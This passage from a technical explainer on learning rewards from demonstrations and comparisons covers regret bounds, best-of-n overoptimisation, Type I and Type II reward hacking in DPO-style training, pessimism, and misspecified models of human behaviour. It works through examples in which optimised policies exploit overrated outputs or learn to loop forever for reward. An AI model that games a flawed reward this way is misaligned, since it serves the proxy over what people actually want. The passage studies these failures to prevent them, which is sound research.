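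The rule also applies to the gamble after its odds have changed. Suppose the learner knows that safe pays 1 and that all payoffs are in the range from 0 to 3. The noisy expert's demonstrations under even odds show that the payoffs for winning and losing add up to 3. Under the new odds, risky could be worth anything from 0.3 to 2.7.

| Policy | Worst possible regret | Regret under the true reward |
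|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1.7 | 0 |
| Always risky | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Risky 71% of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The robust choice, which has the best guarantee, is to gamble 71% of the time, but in truth the agent should never gamble. The guarantee also depends on the limits on the payoffs. Without them, losses can be of any size by Theorem 4.2, and no choice is robust.

Lazzati and Metelli also provide an algorithm, Rob-ReL, for the narrower problem of estimating how much better one given policy is than another. They tested it on a simulated three-lane road with three kinds of object that an imaginary person, Alice, values differently. The learner received six pieces of feedback, some demonstrations and some comparisons, and had to estimate how much Alice prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true answer was 0.39. The feedback was consistent with any value from −0.62 to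 1.02, so the algorithm returned the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst possible error of 0.82. Using an arbitrary reward from the feasible set could have produced an error as large as 1.64.

The experiment is a small demonstration in which the learner knew the policies and the environment exactly. The interval includes zero, so the feedback did not determine which policy Alice prefers. An arbitrary reward would have given a single number that did not show this uncertainty. Rob-ReL does not choose a policy to deploy, and the paper leaves algorithms for most other uses to future work.

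Lazzati and Metelli point out that some imitation learning methods already follow the robust rule, because they look for the policy that does least badly compared with the expert under the worst reward in some set. GAIL, which trains a policy against a classifier, has a similar form. If the output has to be a reward function, the safest reward may lie outside the feasible set, just as the midpoint between two towns may lie in neither. Whether the output is a policy or a reward, the guarantee holds only if the feasible set contains the true reward, and a wrong model of the person can exclude it.

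## Proofs about finite data and hard optimisation

A reward learned from limited data can be accurate for nearly every behaviour and still produce a bad policy. Optimisation selects the behaviour with the highest score, and sometimes that behaviour scores highest because the learned reward overestimates it.

### Where the regret comes from

Let J be the true value of a policy and Ĵ its value under the proxy. Let π* be the best policy and π̂ the one that training produces. The regret of π̂ splits into three parts:

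$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)}_{\text{error on the best policy}} + \underbrace{\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)}_{\le\, 0 \text{ if } \hat\pi \text{ maximises } \hat J} + \underbrace{\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{error on the chosen policy}}$$

If training has found the policy with the highest proxy value, the middle part cannot add regret. All the regret then comes from underrating the best policy or overrating the chosen one.

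*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) proves a version of this formula for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset. The paper explains why error on the chosen policy is more dangerous than error on the best policy. The best policy doesn't depend on the data, so the error on it averages zero if the estimates are unbiased. The chosen policy does depend on the data, because training picks it for its high estimate, and this favours policies whose value was overestimated.

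Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0, and the learner has one noisy measurement of each, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten measurements averages about 1.5, even though each measurement is unbiased. If nine of the actions instead have a hundred measurements each and the tenth has only one, the tenth has the highest estimate about 44% of the time, compared with 10% when the data are equal, because its estimate is much noisier.

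### A worked example with best-of-n sampling

The simplest way to optimise a language model against a reward is best-of-n sampling. The developer samples n outputs from the model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so a larger n means harder optimisation.

Suppose one output in 1,000 has a true value of 0 but a proxy score of 2. The proxy scores all other outputs correctly, and their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The proxy's average error on random outputs is 0.002, and a test on 500 random outputs would miss the fault 61% of the time.

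Whenever the sample contains a bad output, best-of-n returns it. Otherwise it returns the best of n ordinary outputs, which averages n/(n + 1). The mean true value is therefore

$$0.999^{\,n} \cdot \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

| n | Mean proxy score | Mean true value | Bad outputs returned | KL formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1% | 1.40 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 3% | 2.43 |
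| 100 | 1.09 | 0.90 | 10% | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 0.37 | 63% | 5.91 |

The true value peaks near n = 31 and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. Experiments with language models have measured the same pattern. At n = 1,000 the true value is lower than with no optimisation. The best possible output is worth 1, so the regret is 0.63. The proxy gives that output the correct score, so all of the regret comes from the proxy's error on the chosen policy.

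The last column shows how far best-of-n has moved from the starting policy, according to the formula

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula, which researchers long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. It is nearly exact when n is small enough that the model is unlikely to write the same output twice. In the paper's counterexample, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability. The KL divergence of its best-of-n policy never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69), but the formula grows without limit as n increases. If the bad output in the table is one particular text, the true divergence never exceeds log 1,000 (about 6.9), even when the policy writes nothing else.

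A KL divergence of 6.9 is therefore enough for complete failure in this example. KL divergence also grows slowly with the number of samples, and going from 10 to 1,000 adds only 4.5. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives bounds for other measures of distance. Swapping the two policies in the definition of the KL divergence changes the bound to n − 1 − log n, which is about 992 for 1,000 samples.

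Two policies with the same KL divergence can also carry different risks. A policy trained with the usual KL penalty multiplies the starting probability of each output by a factor proportional to exp(score/β). In this example, it produces the bad output 1.7% of the time with β = 0.5, 43% with β = 0.2 and 99.5% with β = 0.1. At β = 0.2, its divergence is about 2.6 and its mean true value is 0.46. Best-of-37 has the same divergence but a mean true value of 0.94. The size of a scoring error matters under the KL penalty, but best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a bad output with a score of 200 would do no more harm under best-of-n than one with a score of 2.

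### Rare options in comparison data

The example simply assumed that one output had a wrong score. With comparisons, such errors are most likely for behaviours that appear in few pairs. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features. They prove that the weights fitted to n comparisons approach the true ones, with an error of order

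$$\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability 1 − δ. But this error is an average over the dataset, which gives little weight to differences that the dataset rarely contains. They also prove that a policy that always takes the action with the highest fitted reward can keep an average regret of at least 0.1, however large n is.

*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) describes what it calls Type I reward hacking, in which the policy moves towards a poor answer that looks good by chance. In its example, there are three possible answers. Most comparisons involve the good answer, so its score is reliable, but a bad answer appears only once, against the good one. If the bad answer's true reward is lower by 1, the Bradley-Terry model still gives it a 27% chance of winning that comparison. When it wins, the best fit to that one result gives the bad answer as high a reward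 as the model allows.

Their proof covers DPO and three related methods. In the worst cases they construct, each method loses more than 0.15 of true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a probability of at least 1/(e(1 + e)), or about 10%. This holds for any dataset of two or more comparisons. The 10% appears to be the product of two probabilities. A pair expected to appear once in the dataset on average has at least a 37% chance of appearing exactly once, and the worse answer then has a 27% chance of being preferred. On this reading, the bad answer has to become rarer as the dataset grows. More comparisons would eventually correct the score of any one answer, but a language model can write so many texts that some will always be rare in the data.

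Type II reward hacking occurs when a good answer that appears in few comparisons loses them by chance, and training makes the model avoid it. In the regret formula, this error comes from underrating the best policy, whereas Type I comes from overrating the chosen one. In Rashidinejad and Tian's construction, the starting policy is already the best available, and training makes it worse by more than 0.1, again with a probability of at least 10%.

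A KL penalty does not necessarily prevent Type I, even though it keeps the policy close to where it started. It measures the distance from the starting policy, whereas the reliability of a score depends on the comparisons, which may come from other models. In the three-answer example, the starting policy gives every answer a probability of one third. Moving entirely to the bad answer gives a KL divergence of only log 3, or about 1.1, which is less than the formula gives for best-of-10. The penalty is the same for moving entirely to the good answer, although the data support only the move to the good answer.

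Drawing the comparisons from the starting policy brings the two distances together. Rashidinejad and Tian point out that earlier guarantees for χPO, a variant of DPO with a stronger penalty, assume the comparisons are drawn this way. Even then, the comparisons contain few of the outputs that the starting policy rarely produces.

### Bad behaviour in demonstration data

Demonstrations leave a more systematic gap in the data because they contain almost only good behaviour. The learner has to extrapolate from it to score bad behaviour.

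Zhu and colleagues show that demonstrations fit the same mathematics as comparisons. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to choices among many options, and maximum entropy IRL treats the expert's trajectory as the winner over every other possible trajectory, including behaviour that nobody has recorded. Nobody has to label these alternatives, so no labeller can favour a bad one by mistake. But the learner cannot list every alternative, so in practice it lowers the scores of those it can sample.

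In the IRL loop and in GAIL, those samples come from the current policy, so its attempts at hacking serve as the missing negative examples.

Training a reward alongside a policy corrects only the errors that the policy reaches. The other errors remain when the reward is frozen, and a new optimiser that searches harder or starts elsewhere may find them. Experiments with frozen IRL rewards have tested this directly. A reward fitted only to expert recordings, with no negative examples, is worse off, because nothing in the data prevents it from giving every behaviour the same high score.

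### A guarantee from matching the expert

If a policy does nearly as well as the expert under every reward that might be the true one, it does nearly as well under the true reward. This gives learning from demonstrations a guarantee that does not depend on identifying the true reward.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an early form of it. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed or whether it has collided. Let μ(π) be the discounted feature counts that a policy produces on average. Its value is then w·μ(π), where w contains the weights. If the learner's counts are within ε of the expert's, the difference in value is

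$$\big|\,w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu(\pi_E)\,\big| \;\le\; \lVert w\rVert_2\,\lVert \mu(\pi)-\mu(\pi_E)\rVert_2 \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

for all weights with a length of at most 1. Their algorithm finds such a policy as follows.

1. Start with any policy.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, train the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

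The agent can then match the expert by picking a policy from the collection at random, with suitable probabilities, at the start of each run. In the tea task without the option of leaving the tea, if the agent chooses between two fixed policies, one for each route, with the expert's probabilities, it delivers and spills the tea as often as the expert does.

Abbeel and Ng also calculate how many demonstrations are enough to estimate the expert's counts. With k features and a probability of failure of at most δ, the number is

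$$m \;\ge\; \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

For two features, a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of 1 on values that cannot exceed 10, and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 1,750 demonstrations. It does not depend on the number of states. The guarantee is still standard, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents it as a reason to match the expert instead of trying to recover the true reward.

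Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, extend the argument beyond weighted features. They describe learning as a game between the policy and a discriminator, which can choose any reward f from a class 𝓕. The discriminator looks for the reward that separates the expert from the policy most clearly, and the policy tries to leave no such reward. If the true reward is in 𝓕 and a task lasts T steps, then

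$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi) \;\le\; \max_{f\in\mathcal F}\Big(\mathbb E_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big) \;\le\; 2T\varepsilon.$$

The first inequality holds because the true reward is one of the rewards the discriminator could have chosen. The second holds when the game is within ε of its equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its choice.

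The εT bound requires the learner to run its own policy in the environment. A learner that only checks its actions in the expert's states may never see where its mistakes lead, and its loss can grow with εT² instead. For a task of T = 100 steps, that loss can be 100 times larger, up to constant factors. Swamy and colleagues list GAIL, maximum entropy IRL and max-margin planning among the methods that the εT bound covers.

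### What the matching guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies to the policy that the full game produces, not to the discriminator's last reward. Once the policy matches the expert exactly, no reward in the class separates them, so even a reward of zero everywhere is a valid final choice for the discriminator. Abbeel and Ng likewise note that their algorithm need not recover the true reward. If a developer freezes the last reward and optimises a new policy against it, the bound does not apply to that policy.

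The reward that the tea robot learned from demonstrations failed in this way. If its IRL loop had continued with the counter as an option, a robot that left the tea there would have delivered less often than the expert, and the next update would have raised the weight on deliveries.

The class of rewards also has to contain the true one. If people care about scratches on the floor but the features count only deliveries and spills, a robot can match the expert on both features and still ruin the floor. Abbeel and Ng bound the damage, but the bound is useful only when the omitted reward is small. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, an omitted reward of at most 0.1 per step can change each policy's value by at most 1, so it can widen the gap to the expert by at most 2.

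Even when all the features are present, their scale matters. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) argues that two policies can have almost the same feature counts but very different values if the true weights are far larger than the algorithm assumes. Suppose the robot spills in one more run per hundred than the expert and otherwise matches it. With a penalty of 20 per spill, this lowers its average reward per run by 0.2. With a penalty of 2,000, it lowers it by 20, which is more than the reward for the tea.

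A developer could respond by allowing a very broad class of rewards, but the policy then has more to match and may need more demonstrations. In Abbeel and Ng's bound, the number of demonstrations grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, prove a bound for their own algorithm that grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, and they think the same analysis would work for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. It is also hard to verify that the game is near equilibrium when the discriminator is a large neural network.

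Finally, matching an expert does not guarantee any improvement on the expert. Syed and Schapire point out that Abbeel and Ng's policy must do almost as well as the expert "but also almost as badly". Their algorithm can do better than the expert if the designer knows whether each feature is good or bad. It chooses the policy that does best relative to the expert under the least favourable weights with the right signs. In the tea task, always taking the hall delivers as much as the noisy expert and never spills, so it is at least as good under any such weights. Its true value is 9, compared with about 8.76 for the expert. The improvement comes from the designer's knowledge of the features, which was not in the demonstrations.

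### Pessimism about uncertain scores

Methods that learn from comparisons can get a guarantee in a different way, by lowering every score in proportion to its uncertainty to directly reduce the error on the chosen policy. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this pessimism with the optimism of agents that can explore. An exploring agent gains from overrating an unfamiliar action because trying it produces data, whereas an agent with a fixed dataset can never find out that it overrated the action.

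Suppose the learner can calculate an uncertainty Γ for each behaviour, so that the true reward is almost certainly within Γ of the estimate r̂. It then optimises r̂ − Γ. This pessimistic score never exceeds the true reward, so the learner cannot overrate the chosen policy. It may underrate the best policy, but by at most 2Γ. The regret therefore satisfies

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2\,\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_t \Gamma(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

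which contains only the uncertainty about what the best policy does. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* proves this bound, including for tasks where the transition probabilities are also unknown.

In the best-of-n example, suppose the uncertainty is 0.05 for ordinary outputs and 2 for the bad one. Subtracting the uncertainty lowers the bad output's score from 2 to 0, and the true value at n = 1,000 rises from 0.37 to almost 1. But if the learner also assigns the bad output an uncertainty of only 0.05, the true value stays at 0.37, because the guarantee depends entirely on recognising which scores are unreliable.

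When it works, pessimism greatly reduces the coverage that a dataset needs. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that ordinary methods need data covering every policy they might choose, because they could overrate a policy that the data miss. Pessimistic methods only need data covering the good policy they are meant to compete with. Zhu and colleagues prove that with a pessimistic version of their fitted reward, regret falls at the rate of the square-root formula above, on problems where the ordinary version's regret stays at 0.1 or more.

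Rashidinejad and Tian's method, POWER, applies the idea to language models. It looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable reward that fits the comparisons well, and adds a bonus for varied output. They prove that the resulting policy falls short of any policy that the data cover by at most an amount that shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. In their example of Type I hacking, POWER finds the best available policy once the weight on pessimism is large enough.

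Uncertainty is harder to estimate for a neural network than for a reward built from a few known features. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several models and uses the lowest of their reward estimates for each answer, so the developer does not need to know how the dataset was produced. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead subtracts a penalty based on the mismatch between a trained network and a fixed one. It proves that, in a simplified model where the learned reward also responds to irrelevant features, the penalty improves the true value of best-of-N by an amount that grows with √log N. The proof sets the penalty's strength in proportion to the size of that fault in the reward, which a developer would not normally know.

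### The price of pessimism

Caution about rare options does not protect good options that the data underrate. POWER loses more than 0.2 in Rashidinejad and Tian's example of Type II hacking. Their remedy, dynamic labels, gradually shifts the label of each comparison towards what the current model predicts. Rare pairs then stop influencing training before they change the model much, while the model still learns from frequent pairs. In their tests on four setups with Llama 3 models, adding dynamic labels raised POWER's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of answer quality, by two to four percentage points. The gain fits the theory, but a benchmark score does not show whether the model lost fewer good answers by chance.

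More training data need not remove the regret caused by pessimism if the data used to calibrate that pessimism stay fixed. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) tests a pessimistic form of DPO on synthetic problems with known rewards. With the calibration data held constant, regret fell as the training data grew, then levelled off above zero. A version with broader pessimism levelled off at a higher regret.

Strict pessimism can also leave the learner with no basis for a choice. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) constructs a case with two candidate answers and several rewards that fit the data. Each answer gets 0 under at least one of these rewards, so its lowest possible score is 0. The pessimistic rule therefore scores them equally and cannot reliably return a good answer. Lazzati and Metelli's rule of minimising the worst regret may still select a mixture of the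 two here, because it compares policies under one reward at a time.

The two guarantees also set different standards. A matching policy does nearly as well as the expert, who may be mediocre, while a pessimistic policy does nearly as well as the best policy the comparisons cover, which may be better than anything the people judging could produce themselves. The pessimistic guarantee holds only if people's answers follow the assumed noise model, because the learner uses that model to infer rewards and uncertainties from them. If the model is wrong, more comparisons can make the learner more certain of the wrong reward. Abbeel and Ng's bound for matching needs no noise model and holds even if the expert acts suboptimally.

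## Proofs about wrong assumptions on how people act and choose

The proofs about unlimited data assumed that people act and choose exactly as the learner's model predicts. When they don't, the learned reward can contain errors that more data will not correct.

The tea robot's expert goes through the hall 88% of the time. Suppose the learner knows that a delivery is worth 10 and only has to infer the penalty for a spill. If it assumes the expert's real discount factor of 0.9, it finds the correct penalty of 20. If it assumes 0.5, it values the hall route less than the expert does, because that route takes an extra step, and it needs a penalty of 60 to explain why the expert goes that way so often. With more recordings, the learner can estimate the 88% more precisely, but it still infers a penalty of 60. Researchers call this kind of mismatch between people and the learner's model of them misspecification.

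### Wanting and planning

Instead of assuming a model of the person, a learner could try to infer it from behaviour along with the reward function. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that behaviour alone cannot reveal both. The paper describes a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and the planner p turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. The learner observes only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

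Suppose an expert always carries the tea through the hall. At least four pairs explain this:

- The expert wants tea without spills and plans well.
- The expert wants spills, but plans so badly that every choice is the worst one available.
- The expert wants nothing and takes the hall out of habit.
- The expert values walking through the hall for its own sake.

A robot optimised for the second reward would cross the wet floor because it is rewarded for spills. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. Recordings from several environments reduce ambiguity when the expert model is known, but they need not help when it is unknown, because a planner can be equally irrational in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a 2017 result by Everitt and others to show that, whatever policy the learner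 chooses, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest regret any policy could have under any reward.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. The paper measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. The explanation that the expert wants spills remains possible, because reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the program. The habit and hall-walking explanations are among the shortest possible. Every explanation has to reproduce the policy, so none can be much shorter than a description of the policy, and these two need little more than that description.

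A realistic explanation also has to specify the person's biases, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate or wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture, with qualitative support, that it is longer than the degenerate ones. The point about reversed rewards does not depend on this conjecture. Both arguments assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could assume the answer by designing a language in which the true explanation is very short.

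The argument rules out learning without assumptions about the person, but modest assumptions may be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree when they judge each other's aims and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Even the weak assumption that people usually choose what is better for them excludes the expert who wants spills. The Boltzmann and MCE models make much stronger assumptions of this kind, and they treat mistakes as random, though many human mistakes are systematic.

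Other researchers have tried to make the model of the person more realistic. According to Skalse and Abate, Evans and others modelled people who discount the future inconsistently, and Singh and others modelled attitudes to risk. Shah and others (2019) learned the planner from data in a separate step, but ran into significant practical difficulties. Chan and others (2021) tested many models from psychology and found that wrong ones caused large errors in the learned reward. These errors shrank as the models improved, which is encouraging because no model of a person will ever be exact.

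### Which mistakes the usual expert models tolerate

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out how far a real expert can depart from the assumed model before the learned reward becomes unreliable. It assumes unlimited data and applies two tests. The weaker test requires the learned reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies the same way.

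| Assumed expert | Departures that preserve the best policies | Departures that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | None | None, and the ranking is unknown even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the best actions remain the most likely ones in every state | A different noise level |
| MCE | A different noise level, and others with no simple description | A different noise level |

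A wrong noise level is harmless because it changes only the scale of the reward. Other errors can leave the optimal policy unchanged but misrank suboptimal ones. Suppose an expert always knows the better of two actions but picks the worse one once in a thousand tries, whatever is at stake. A learner that assumes Boltzmann noise will conclude that every mistake lowers the value by log(0.999/0.001), or about 6.9, whether it scratches a table or starts a fire. The best action still has the highest value, so an optimal policy for the learned reward will be right, but a suboptimal one may accept a fire to avoid two scratches.

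Pass-or-fail tests do not measure the size of an error, so Skalse and Abate (2024) use a distance between reward functions in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They replace each reward with the smallest version that potential shaping and redistribution can produce, rescale both to the same length, and take half the distance between them. The result lies between 0 and 1, and is 0 only if the two rewards rank all policies identically. Hong and others (2022) had used the plain numerical distance. Skalse and Abate criticise this choice because two tiny rewards can be numerically close and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

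With the better measure, they conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the reward. The logarithm in the fumbling example illustrates how. If the expert fumbles once in a thousand tries in one room and once in a million in another, the behaviour in the two rooms is almost identical, but the learner will infer that mistakes in the second room are twice as bad.

### A wrong discount factor, step by step

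None of the standard expert models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Theorem 3.7 in the 2022 paper extends this to any model in which potential shaping leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged. In the argument below, γ is the expert's real discount factor and γ̂ is the one that the learner assumes.

1. The learner finds a reward under which an expert with discount γ̂ would behave as the real expert did.
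2. Shaping that reward with γ̂ does not change the predicted behaviour. Every shaped version fits the data equally well, and the learner may return any of them.
3. A policy that uses the correct discount γ then optimises this reward. The shaping payments no longer cancel, and the return of a trajectory changes by

$$-\Phi(s_0) + (\hat\gamma - \gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\Phi(s_{t+1}).$$

4. Each visited state now carries a bonus or a penalty in proportion to its potential Φ. If actions affect which states the agent visits, a suitable potential changes the best policy.

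In the tea task, the learner assumed a discount of 0.5 and inferred a penalty of 60. If a potential of 20 is added to the hall and zero elsewhere, entering the hall gives a reward of 10 and leaving it for the sofa gives −10. At a discount of 0.5, the hall route is still worth 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the wet floor is still worth 3, so the fit is unchanged. At the correct discount of 0.9, the hall route is worth only 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1, while the wet floor is worth 3. The robot therefore crosses the wet floor and incurs a true regret of 2, even though it is in the same house and had unlimited data.

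If γ̂ is the discount that matters for the new policy, the same argument applies to the true reward. Two true rewards that differ by shaping with γ produce the same expert behaviour but can have different best policies under γ̂. The learner gets the same data in both cases, so its output must be wrong in at least one of them.

The theorem matters less when the learned reward is used only to imitate the expert. A robot that plans with the same wrong discount of 0.5 still prefers the hall by 5 to 3, because the planning error cancels the inference error. The learned reward becomes unreliable when someone corrects the discount, moves the reward to another task or reads it as a description of what the expert wants. Skalse and Abate point out that engineers often choose the discount somewhat arbitrarily, and that inferring it from an expert's behaviour can be difficult.

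A wrong belief about transition probabilities causes the same problem through redistribution. If the learner thinks the robot slips one time in twenty instead of one in ten, it infers a spill penalty of 50. The learner can also be wrong about which options the expert considered. If it wrongly believes the expert knew of a dry back door, it may conclude that the expert dislikes using that door. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and others showing that such mistakes are sometimes catastrophic.

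There are exceptions. For example, the discount does not affect which policy is best if only one transition in the task has any reward. Skalse and Abate also presume that a nearly correct discount leads to nearly correct policies, though the 2022 paper does not prove it. The formula above suggests that this depends on the reward being bounded, because a large enough potential makes even a small difference between γ̂ and γ matter.

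### People whose preferences change with time

Standard IRL assumes exponential discounting, where each step of delay reduces a reward by the same factor. Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. It gives a reward after t steps a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means steeper discounting.

Only exponential discounting guarantees that people won't reverse their plans merely because time has passed. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16, the later benefit 30, and going home 0. Suppose the person discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward t steps away by 1 + kt, with k = 1. The plan to join and exercise is then worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person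 joins. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home.

A person buys a gym membership and never uses it. A learner that assumes this person is a perfect expert with exponential discounting, and that fixes the reward for going home at zero, must infer that buying a membership is pleasant in itself. A policy optimised on this reward buys memberships and never exercises.

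A better model of discounting doesn't fully solve the problem. The paper proves that when people discount non-exponentially, IRL generally cannot learn enough about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy. Part of the difficulty is deciding what "optimal" means for someone who wants to exercise tomorrow but no longer wants to when tomorrow comes.

### Judging outcomes or judging decisions

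Learning from comparisons requires a different assumption, about what people look at when they judge. Most methods apply the Bradley-Terry model to the reward collected in each of two fragments of behaviour. For fragments σ₁ and σ₂, this return-based model is

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(\sum_{\sigma_2} r - \sum_{\sigma_1} r\big)}.$$

Knox and colleagues argue that people also consider where a fragment starts and ends. In one of their examples, a car races towards a wall but has not hit it yet, while another car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has collected more reward so far, but most people would probably prefer the second car's driving. Their alternative uses regret, adding up how far each action falls short of the best one available:

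$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big], \qquad P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(\text{regret}(\sigma_1) - \text{regret}(\sigma_2)\big)}.$$

V*(s) is the value of acting optimally from state s, and Q*(s,a) is the value of taking action a first and acting optimally afterwards. If nothing happens by chance, the regret of a fragment is the value at its start minus both its total reward and the value at its end. The two models also differ in how they treat luck. Buying a lottery ticket that happens to win rates well by return but still counts as a bad decision by regret.

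If people judge by regret, unlimited comparisons of fragments of any fixed length identify the best policies. Fragments that contain only optimal actions have zero regret, and all others have more. The learner can therefore find the fragments that no other fragment beats, and these reveal the optimal actions in every state. The proof holds whether or not the comparisons are noisy, and the learner doesn't need to know the discount factor.

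Return-based comparisons have no such general guarantee, even if people follow the return-based model exactly. They fail in the earlier gamble and maze examples, and Knox and colleagues show that they can also fail if each fragment is a single step, because the discount then has no effect on the answers. The positive results for noisy comparisons are consistent with these failures because they assume a known discount and either whole trajectories or fragments of different lengths.

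To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught paid volunteers a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. The reward was +50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and usually −1 or −2 for each move. The volunteers knew these values and each compared 40 to 50 pairs of short drives. After removing people who had misunderstood the game or been inattentive, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

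The regret-based model predicted the answers better. It assigned the actual answers a typical probability of about 57% (an average loss of 0.57), compared with 54% (0.62) for the return-based model and 50% (0.69) for guessing. Even among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the drive that ended in a better position relative to its start. Rewards learned with the regret-based model also produced near-optimal policies more often when there were few comparisons, though both models did well with larger samples.

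The evidence supports the claim that people consider more than summed reward, but it comes from one small game with known rewards. The game also had no chance events, so it could not test whether people ignore luck. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on the instructions they are given.

### When a harmless misreading creates a loop

If people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by summed reward, the learner mistakes the quality of each action for its reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, prove that this mistake is harmless if the learned function is exact. The function gives 0 to the best action in each state and less to every other action, so maximising it leads to the same policies as maximising the true reward. It equals the true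 reward after potential-based shaping, with each state's optimal value as its potential.

The danger comes from a constant in the reward that the comparisons do not determine. Suppose an agent in a corridor loses 1 reward for every step until it reaches a goal. A step towards the goal has no regret. A step away has a regret of 2, because the agent loses 1 on that step and 1 more on the step back. If people only compare fragments of equal length, adding 1.5 to the reward for every step raises the totals of both fragments equally, so the new reward fits their answers just as well.

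| Movement | True reward | Regret judgement read as reward | The same with 1.5 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the goal | −1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| One step away | −1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| One step away and one back | −2 | −2 | 1 |

The agent now earns 1 every time it steps away and back. With a discount of 0.99, an agent next to the goal gets 1.5 for finishing and about 49.5 for circling forever. The true value is −100 for circling and −1 for finishing, so the regret is 99. Circling earns more than finishing at any discount above about 0.76.

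The loop is rewarded because the learner assumes a return-based model and is given only fragments of equal length. The regret judgements are not the cause, since judgements of summed reward leave the same constant undetermined, as in the maze example. A learner that used the regret-based model would detect the error, because rewarding the agent for staying changes which actions have zero regret.

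Choosing the highest-scoring action in each state would also avoid the loop, since adding a constant to the scores does not change which action scores highest. In 1,080 runs on small simulated grids, Knox and colleagues compared this rule with treating the scores as a reward. The two methods performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the sign of the most rewarding loop's total correctly predicted which method did better. If the total is positive, the agent keeps moving forever, which is bad if the task should end but can help if it should not.

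Another remedy is to include fragments that continue after the goal, where every further step has a reward of zero by definition. Adding 1.5 to each step before the goal then raises "away and back" by 3 but "reach the goal and wait" by only 1.5, so the altered reward no longer fits the comparisons. In the simulations, including these fragments moved the highest score in each state closer to zero, but not exactly to zero. Many experiments instead give every episode the same length, which makes the added constant harmless but can hide the problem.

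For a language model that writes a single answer, the misreading has no effect. But if a developer added up such scores over a conversation, a positive free constant would reward the model for prolonging the conversation.

### What each source has to assume

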